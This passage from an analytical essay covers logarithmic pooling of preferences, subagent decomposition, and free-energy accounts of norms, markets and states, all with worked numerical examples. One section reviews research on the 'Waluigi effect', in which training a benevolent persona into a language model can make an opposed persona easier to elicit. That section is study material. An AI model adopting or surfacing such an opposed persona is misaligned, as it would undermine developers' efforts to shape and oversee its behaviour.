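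With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. If x_i is member i's probability of noodles and x is the pool's, the gain simplifies to

Δ_i = (x − x_i) ln[x_i / (1 − x_i)].

Because the pool averages log-odds, x lies between the members' probabilities. If Mia has noodles 90% of the time and Leo 70%, the pool has them 82% of the time. The group chooses their shared favorite more consistently than Leo does, so he gains 0.10 nats, but less consistently than Mia does, so she loses 0.17. If their favorites differ, both lose. The published proof covers two agents, but the argument extends to any number because one member is always the most extreme.

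Adding a third outcome makes it possible for every member to gain, because the members can then share a favorite while disagreeing about the other two. The table gives percentages for noodles, burgers and salad, with equal weights.

| Mia | Leo | Logarithmic pool | Each one's gain (nats) | Each one's gain under linear pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 7, 3 | 90, 3, 7 | 90.8, 4.6, 4.6 | +0.006 | −0.017 |
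| 90, 9, 1 | 90, 1, 9 | 93.8, 3.1, 3.1 | +0.040 | −0.088 |
| 80, 10, 10 | 10, 80, 10 | 42.5, 42.5, 15.0 | −0.78 | −0.73 |

More disagreement about the rare outcomes increases the gain, because each person almost rules out the other's second choice. The paper's general construction uses this pattern for any number of members. They all nearly always choose the same outcome, and each has its own second choice that the others almost rule out.

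Disagreement about the favorite has the opposite effect. In the last row, each person's gain depends only on how often their own favorite comes up, and each needs it to come up more than 80% of the time. Two different favorites can't both do that, so no choice of weights lets both people gain. The paper proves that such incompatible groups exist for any number of agents.

The gain also depends on how finely a modeler lists the outcomes. If burgers and salad count as one outcome, "something else", then Mia and Leo in the first row have identical distributions and gain nothing from pooling. Coarse-graining hides their mutual gain, just as it hid the conflict between the two thermostats. More generally, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that with logarithmic pooling, merging outcomes before pooling can give a different answer from merging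 them afterward. Linear pooling avoids this problem, but its result can depend on whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling.

### Where the gain comes from

The logarithmic pool minimizes a quantity with the same form as variational free energy. For any distribution P,

Σ β_i KL[P ‖ P_i] = KL[P ‖ pool] − ln Z.

The left side is the weighted sum of P's divergences from the members. It is lowest when P is the logarithmic pool. The minimum, −ln Z, measures how much the members disagree, and is 0.008 nats in the first row of the table and 0.41 nats in the last.

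However, each member's divergence was zero when it acted alone, so by this measure no member can gain by joining. The gains in the table appear only because the paper measures welfare differently. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) distinguishes the two measures. A "divergence" objective favors matching the preferred distribution, while an "evidence" objective favors outcomes that are probable under it. The two differ by an entropy term. As *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains, the evidence objective favors the mode, the single most preferred outcome.

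The log score is an evidence objective. Under it, Mia could gain 0.28 nats by having noodles every evening, which is 50 times what she gains from pooling with Leo and the most she could gain in any group. If she instead cares about having the right mix, she already gets it alone. Every member can gain only because Mia acts to get the right mix while the paper measures her gain by the log score.

A defender could say that Mia would like noodles every evening but chooses imperfectly, like the players with limited rationality in the free-energy equilibria. Pooling would then make her more consistent, as majority voting did for the committee at the slot machine. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means that Mia gains mostly by becoming more consistent. She would gain even more by pooling with a more decisive copy of herself.

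The paper uses the log score because developers train language models to maximize it. But training scores a model on text from the world, and the model does best by matching how often each word occurs there. When the outcome comes from the world, logarithmic pooling has a much stronger guarantee. Whichever outcome occurs, the pool's log score exceeds the weighted average of the members' scores by exactly −ln Z. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites a general result by Neyman and Roughgarden, which implies that no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement in log score over trusting a random expert. If the last row of the table contained forecasts, pooling would improve the log score by 0.41 nats, whereas each member loses 0.78 nats when the same numbers are preferences.

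The comparison with acting alone can also be too demanding, because "alone" here means that one agent fully controls the outcome. If the two players in the original Prisoner's Dilemma pool their preferences with equal weights, each loses 0.87 nats compared with dictating the outcome, but gains 0.62 nats compared with mutual defection, which is what they would get without an agreement.

### Agents inside agents

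The theory is meant to apply at every scale, so a member can itself be a pool of subagents. A modeler can replace a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution, and divide the member's weight among them, without changing the group's distribution.

The paper proves that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. All but one can be chosen freely, and those choices determine the last. For instance, half of the original Mia could be a subagent that has salad on 80% of evenings if the other half has noodles on 99.4%. Since almost any split is possible, finding one is not evidence that Mia has those parts.

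The paper proves that copying an agent and slightly altering the copies generally doesn't make every member gain, because small alterations around a fixed pool produce gains and losses that average out to zero. An exception occurs when the copies differ only over outcomes that the pool makes equally likely. For example, two agents with the nearly identical distributions (90%, 5.1%, 4.9%) and (90%, 4.9%, 5.1%) each gain about 0.00001 nats.

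A member that gains from a group may contain a subagent that loses. The paper proves this with a subagent that gives almost no probability to an outcome the group still sometimes chooses. A subagent that extreme would already lose inside its own parent, so the proof leaves open whether a subagent can lose when every member gains at each step. The following example, which uses new numbers for both friends and equal weights in all pools, shows that a subagent can still lose overall.

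| | Noodles | Burgers | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's appetite | 85% | 14.6% | 0.4% |
| Mia's concern for her health | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Mia, the pool of these two | 92.5% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Leo | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| Mia and Leo pooled | 93.6% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The two subagents gain 0.03 and 0.09 nats inside Mia, and Mia and Leo gain 0.02 and 0.05 nats by pooling. But the appetite subagent is 0.04 nats worse off in the pair than alone, because the pair has salad far more often than the subagent would on its own.

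Unanimous coherence between adjacent levels therefore doesn't guarantee unanimous coherence across three levels. For example, citizens may benefit from their states, and the states from the federation, without the citizens benefiting from the federation. Subagents similar enough to their parent do share its gain, but in that case there is little internal conflict.

### Personas in language models

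*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* applies the theory to language models, which typically add up scores for each possible next word and turn the totals into probabilities with a softmax. Adding these scores is a form of logarithmic pooling. The paper addresses the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to have a benevolent persona ("Luigi") can make the opposite persona ("Waluigi") easier to elicit.

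If Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall distribution has to stay almost the same, other weights must cancel the change. The paper proves that an opposed persona then gains weight, unless personas aligned with Luigi lose some. This result depends on the distribution staying almost the same, but developers usually train a persona to change what the model does. Another theorem states that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same small change to the model. Bringing out Waluigi adds a new direction for adjusting the model, but the calculation doesn't count the change needed to bring it out.

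The paper doesn't claim that such personas exist as identifiable parts of a particular model. In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor measured the welfare gap for components of three trained language models, without assuming that the components are agents. The measurements were stable on held-out data, but whether they carried over to other text collections depended on the model's architecture and on how finely the researchers divided the model into components.

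### Weights and honest reports

The theory takes the weights as given, although they can determine whether everyone gains. In the first row of the earlier table, Mia and Leo both gain only if each has at least about 37% of the weight. If Mia has 90%, she gains 0.005 nats and Leo loses 0.022. Forecasters can earn weight by being accurate, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) presents an algorithm that learns good weights from past results. Preferences can't be scored for accuracy, so the members would have to negotiate their weights.

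Members may also misstate their distributions, even when they all have the same goals, as Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) show in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*. In their example, a group of two people divides its money between bets for and against an event according to the average of the probabilities they report. If they believe 20% and 40%, they report 0% and 80% in equilibrium, and the group acts on 40%, which is the second person's belief. If they believe 30% and 60%, they report 0% and 100%, and the group acts on 50%.

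Logarithmic pooling also rewards exaggeration because of the veto. In the pair with different favorites, suppose Mia reports 98% for noodles, 0.01% for burgers and 1.99% for salad. Leo can do the same with noodles and burgers reversed. The table shows how much each gains over acting alone, measured by their true preferences.

| | Noodles | Burgers | Salad | Mia's gain (nats) | Leo's gain (nats) |
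|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 42% | 42% | 15% | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Only Mia exaggerates | 85% | 2% | 12% | +0.11 | −1.61 |
| Both exaggerate | 25% | 25% | 50% | −1.15 | −1.15 |

Mia and Leo each do better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. Their choice of reports is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma, and they end up with salad half the time, though neither likes it much.

Payments can reduce the incentive to misreport. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study people who report beliefs about a future event and also care about the decision that depends on their reports. How far any payment scheme can reduce manipulation depends on how sensitive the decision is to the reports, how large the competing interests are, how much money is available and how many people report. But paying for accuracy requires a later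 event that shows who was right, and there is no such event for how much Mia dislikes burgers.

Without payments, the options are limited. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) notes that if members can have any preferences at all, only a dictatorship gives nobody a reason to misreport. Mia and Leo could instead pick one of themselves at random each evening to choose dinner. Neither could then gain by vetoing the other's favorite. But this is linear pooling, so if each chooses as they would alone, at least one will be worse off than alone.

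## Whether societies and cultures minimize free energy as single agents

Proponents of the free-energy principle extend it to countries and languages, although nobody has a list of the members or the options for either, as a few friends choosing a dinner would. They make two different claims. The weak claim is that people keep their own surprise low partly by sharing norms. The strong claim is that a society is itself an agent with its own generative model. Neither claim implies the other. People could rely on shared norms even if their society were not an agent, and a society could behave like an agent while many of its members found life in it hard to predict.

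### Learning what other people expect

The best-known version of the weak form comes from *Thinking through other minds* (Veissière, 2019). The title refers to inferring what other people expect of the world and of each other, and using this to guide one's own behavior. On this account, other people's expectations are the main regularities that humans use to predict and organize behavior. Children learn a culture mostly by taking part in its practices, such as meals and ceremonies, which direct their attention to what matters to the people around them.

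For example, a newcomer to a city doesn't know which side of an escalator people stand on. If the newcomer thinks both sides are equally likely, seeing where each person stands gives 0.69 nats of surprise. Once the newcomer learns that 95% of people stand on the right, the average falls to 0.20 nats, and the newcomer no longer blocks the people behind. The left side would have worked just as well, so the newcomer has to learn the rule from other people rather than from the escalator.

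The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries, several of them critical. In *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free-energy principle* (2020), Matteo Colombo objects that the principle equates an outcome's value with its probability. Following a norm would then always be adaptive, but many norms plainly aren't adaptive. If the families in a village all expect one another to go into debt for weddings, for example, their spending is predictable but makes them poorer. The weak form is compatible with such cases if it means only that norms make people easier to predict, not that predictable behavior is good for them.

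Martin Fortier-Davy argues in another commentary that people acquire much of their culture without thinking through other minds. An apprentice potter, for instance, learns a lot from how the clay collapses. Fortier-Davy also argues that a Bayesian theory of culture doesn't need the free-energy principle. Robert Mirski and colleagues argue that reducing prediction error can't account for the norms that emerge in a culture. For example, a guest in a bright green coat may be as surprising as one who insults the host, but only the insult is wrong.

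In their reply, *TTOM in action*, Veissière, Constant and colleagues (2020) treat the critiques as reasons to refine the theory rather than abandon it. They discuss how to test it, and plan to add emotions, individual differences and history. One useful test would separate what people expect from what they do. Suppose visitors to a park clearly disapprove of walking on the grass, but most do it when they think they are alone. A newcomer who sees both and learns mainly from others' expectations should keep to the path, while one who copies behavior should cross the grass.

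### A population that splits over one idea

Shared expectations can also divide a population. In *Small steps for mankind*, Kastel, Hesp and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 agents. At the start, 49 supported the same idea with varying strength, and one firmly supported the opposite idea. At each of 100 time points, every agent chose a partner or stayed at home. Partners told each other how much they supported the idea and showed how good or bad they felt. The agents learned which idea went with good feelings, and feeling good made them speak more confidently. They also formed habits of saying the same things and visiting the same people.

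Kastel and colleagues first tested a single pair of agents with opposite beliefs over 18 time steps. The agents kept their own beliefs when both assigned low precision to what they heard, and their beliefs converged when both assigned it high precision.

Under the printed rule for updating a belief, agents count their own statements as evidence. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in an idea and says so, while its partner expresses only 20% support. If the agent gives both statements a precision of 0.5, its own statement multiplies its odds by 3 and its partner's divides them by 2. The odds rise from 9 to 13.5, so the agent ends the conversation 93% confident. Federated inference avoids this by not letting agents hear themselves. In the simulation, confidence fades between meetings, which partly offsets the effect.

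Agents choose partners by expected free energy. Its main component is the divergence between what an agent expects to hear and what it prefers to hear. The table gives this divergence in nats for agents with a strong confirmation bias and agents with a weak one, using illustrative preferences of 95–5 and 60–40, respectively, in favor of the agent's own idea.

| Possible partner | Expected support for the agent's idea | Strong bias | Weak bias |
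|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded acquaintance | 90% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Stranger | 50% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Known opponent | 10% | 2.38 | 0.55 |

The strongly biased agent visits the acquaintance, and the weakly biased one visits the stranger. The second choice comes from a mild preference that an uncertain prospect happens to match, though it looks like curiosity. Another term is supposed to reward visits to people the agent hasn't seen recently, but as printed it adds 0.1 to their score, which makes them slightly *less* attractive. The order in the table is the same with either sign.

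In the main run, the population split into two camps of roughly equal size, which their members sustained by choosing whom to talk to. The figure caption for this run gives the share of agents with a strong confirmation bias as 5% in one place and half in another. Most agents ended up with the new idea when 15% had a strong bias, while most kept the old one when 85% did.

Kastel and colleagues compare the even split to votes such as the Brexit referendum, but the split was uneven in the other two runs they show, so it depends on the mix of agents. They also compare the spread of the new idea to Everett Rogers's theory of innovation, in which innovators and early adopters make up 16% of a population. The match is not close, because in the run where the new idea won, 85% of the agents had only a weak bias toward others who agreed with them.

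The paper describes the split as minimizing the group's free energy, but it plots only the agents' beliefs. A rough calculation partly supports the description. Suppose there are two equal camps and everyone expects a partner to agree with probability 90%. The average surprise per conversation is 0.11 nats if people talk only within their camp and about 1.2 if they talk at random, so separation greatly lowers the total. But agreement among all 50 agents would also give 0.11, and the initial population, with its one dissenter, would average only 0.19 even with random conversations. Avoiding each other therefore lowers surprise once two camps exist, but this doesn't explain why having two camps would be better for the population than having one.

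"Cumulative culture" usually means that people improve on what earlier generations passed down, as with tools. This simulation has no generations and only one yes-or-no idea, and neither answer works better. Kastel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain where new ideas come from, that their agents have no practical needs such as food or warmth, and that real children can't choose whom they learn from. The results illustrate the weak form, since each agent controls its own surprise by choosing its company, and this doesn't require the population as a whole to have a model.

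### What a society would need to be an agent

Proponents of the strong form look for a model in what people build as well as in their heads. *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* (2019), by Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues, treats organisms and their surroundings as coupled systems. Organisms modify their niches, which then help coordinate behavior over longer times and distances than any one organism could. On a footpath, for example, every walker flattens the grass a little, which makes the route easier to find, and after some years the path reflects where thousands of people wanted to go.

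Boik (2024), in *CogNarr Ecosystem*, describes a coordinated group of humans as a cognitive organism whose "cognitive architecture" consists of its members and their norms, institutions and tools. Boik also cites Avel Guénin-Carlut, who applies active inference to city-states and views them as intelligent biological entities.

A footpath stores information without being an agent, so under the strong form of the claim a society must also have a boundary, a steady state, a place where shared beliefs are encoded, and actions by the whole. An ancient walled city is a promising candidate because goods enter through a few gates, harvests and taxes recur every year, scribes keep lists of grain, and rulers send out armies. But the lists and armies belong more obviously to the palace than to the farmers who feed it.

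Modern societies have less obvious boundaries. A state can inspect what crosses its border by road, but anyone who phones a cousin abroad also exchanges signals with the outside. If we apply de Vries's method for the bakery, the blanket consists of the outward-facing senses and actions of every resident. We can define this blanket, subject to the formal problems with such blankets, but the government has no special place in it. A wheat market has a similar problem because many of its traders also trade corn. Languages are harder still because English and Spanish can influence each other within a bilingual person without a word being spoken, and de Vries's first condition rules out this kind of direct internal connection.

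Whether a society appears to be in a steady state depends on the timescale. English changes little in ten years but a great deal in a thousand. Markets go through booms and crashes, and states adopt new constitutions. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer make a more fundamental objection in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). As enactivists, they see cognition as something an organism does in its surroundings, shaped by its own history. They argue that this history conflicts with a fixed steady state, because organisms can change the variables and constraints that describe them. A parliament does something similar when it abolishes slavery or creates a market in carbon permits. The path-based version of the free-energy principle drops the steady-state assumption, but a modeler still has to specify the society's variables in advance.

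### Beliefs held in prices and words

Under idealized conditions, a market can encode a belief exactly. Suppose two traders bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. One has 60% of the money and thinks rain is 80% likely, and the other has 40% and thinks it 30% likely. Each divides all their money between "rain" and "no rain" in proportion to their beliefs, a strategy known as Kelly betting. The share of the money on rain, and therefore the price of a contract that pays 1 if it rains, is

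0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

If it rains, the first trader's share of the money becomes 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.60, or 80%. This is Bayes' rule, with shares of money in place of the prior and posterior probabilities that each trader's forecast is the right one. So the market as a whole performs exact inference, and the distribution of money stores the result. But the market learns by taking money from the trader whose forecast was worse, so what is learning for the market is a loss for that trader. The richer trader's forecast also counts for more from the start.

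Tadahiro Taniguchi's theory of collective predictive coding extends the idea behind the naming game to whole societies. In this theory, each member perceives part of the world, and language is a shared variable that the population infers from all these perceptions. Taniguchi and colleagues also apply the theory to science, where experiments supply the observations and peer review plays a role like that of the listener who accepts or rejects a name.

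The proof for the naming game requires speakers to report honestly. Without honest reporting, a scientific community can reach a false belief even if every laboratory analyzes its own data perfectly. Suppose 40 laboratories test a drug that doesn't work, with a test that is positive for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. About two laboratories will get a positive result. Positive results help researchers' careers more, so those two laboratories may be the only ones to publish. Readers who don't know about the other 38 results should then multiply the odds that the drug works by 16 for each positive result, or 256 in total. Including the 38 negative results would reduce those odds to practically zero.

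Even if the theory is right about language, the language is a belief and its speakers are the group that holds it. A language has no senses or actions apart from those of its speakers. A market can come close to having a single belief, but it doesn't act on that belief as a whole. It affects what farmers plant, but the farmers do the planting. A state does act as a whole, since laws specify whose signature counts as an act of the state. But it doesn't clearly have a single belief, because its many archives, budgets and forecasts may not agree.

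### When an institution's certainty costs others theirs

A state's institutions can also reduce their own uncertainty by increasing everyone else's. Suppose a passport office has 16 half-hour appointments a day, and one visitor in ten fails to turn up. The office's uncertainty about whether a slot will be used is 0.33 nats, or 5.2 nats a day for all 16 slots. It then tells all the visitors, plus a few in reserve, to come at eight, and calls them in random order. This uncertainty nearly disappears because the clerk is almost never idle. But each visitor now faces at least 16 equally likely times, an uncertainty of at least 2.77 nats per visitor and more than 44 nats a day in total.

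A modeler who used the office's records to represent the state's beliefs would see only the improvement. If the modeler also inferred the state's preferences from what regularly happens, the state would appear to prefer long waits. The two habitual defectors posed the same problem, but here one side sets the rules. Hoey likewise notes that a group may keep its members' surprise low while raising free energy outside the group. When the group is an elite, most of its own society is outside it.

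*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) uses active inference to argue that social power depends on attracting the attention of people who can help carry out one's plans, and on processing information well. The two reinforce each other. For example, a minister with a large staff can consider more options, which attracts more people who want to work for the minister.

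Much of this power works through scripts, which are shared narratives, habits and rules that direct attention. People may follow a script while understanding its implications fairly well. They may also be subject to one that doesn't reduce their uncertainty in the long run, which Albarracin and colleagues call coercive domination. They write that today's dominant strategies minimize uncertainty "for the very few". They also cite Mark Fisher's argument that narratives about personal responsibility leave individuals to deal with stress that the system produces. The visitors in the passport office are a small example of this.

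Albarracin and colleagues also say that strong narratives, such as "us versus them", greatly reduce uncertainty, which they equate with variational free energy. But uncertainty can fall while free energy rises. Suppose a town has a housing shortage with three equally likely causes, one of which is outsiders. A politician blames outsiders, without evidence, and the residents become 98% sure of it. The entropy of their belief falls from 1.10 to 0.11 nats. But all three causes explained the shortage equally well, so accuracy stays the same while complexity, and therefore free energy, rises by 0.99 nats.

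The claim is correct if the narrative replaces the prior. Albarracin and colleagues describe something like this, in which agents can incorporate a narrative into their generative model instead of treating it as one possibility among others. The complexity term then disappears. But if the outsiders leave and the shortage continues, the residents' surprise is 3.9 nats under the new prior, compared with 0.41 if they had kept all three explanations in mind. By then, the politician may already have won the election. The narrative lowered the politician's uncertainty about the result but left the residents with a worse model of their town.

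### Whether anything could count against the strong form

Many enactivists deny that even an individual needs an internal model, and a group seems to need one even less. People who keep to the right on a sidewalk can avoid collisions without anything in the town representing the rule. A common reply is that an agent embodies a model and need not contain one. Kastel and colleagues describe the brain and body in this way. This reply allows societies to have models too, but it makes the strong form of the claim less interesting, since embodying a model may mean only that a modeler can describe the society's behavior as inference. The theorem by which even a doorstop has a trivial model shows how little this could amount to.

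Other philosophers object that a description this permissive can't be tested, and Boik's distinction between functional and dysfunctional cognition illustrates the worry. Boik suggests that unsolved problems such as climate change and poverty might be symptoms of dysfunctional group cognition. A society then counts as a cognitive organism whether or not it solves its problems. Albarracin and colleagues' examples of coercion could also be classed as dysfunctions, which would give no reason to doubt that the society is one organism.

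Defenders can answer by making specific predictions. A related idea has already been tested on data from the trading platform that Krafft and colleagues studied, where popularity hardly tracked the posterior it was supposed to match. This failed prediction is informative, though it counts against only one model of one population.

The walled city's grain reserves could provide a test. Suppose the reserves are proportional to how often the city expects the harvest to fail, and past reserves fit an estimate based on two failures in 20 years. If the next two harvests fail, the expected rate should rise from 10% to 4/22, or 18%, and the reserves should grow by about 80%. Alternatively, officials might store more grain whenever they expect to sell it at a profit. The two explanations predict different reserves when prices rise for some other reason, such as a war abroad.

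Even if the granaries passed, the belief could belong to the officials who run them. If the city has one model, the same belief should also guide its taxes, planting and treaties, and these should all change together after the bad harvests. This test is easier to carry out on modern states because their ministries publish forecasts. If the treasury budgets for 2% inflation while the pension ministry plans for 4%, and the gap persists after both have seen the same data, the state has at least two models.
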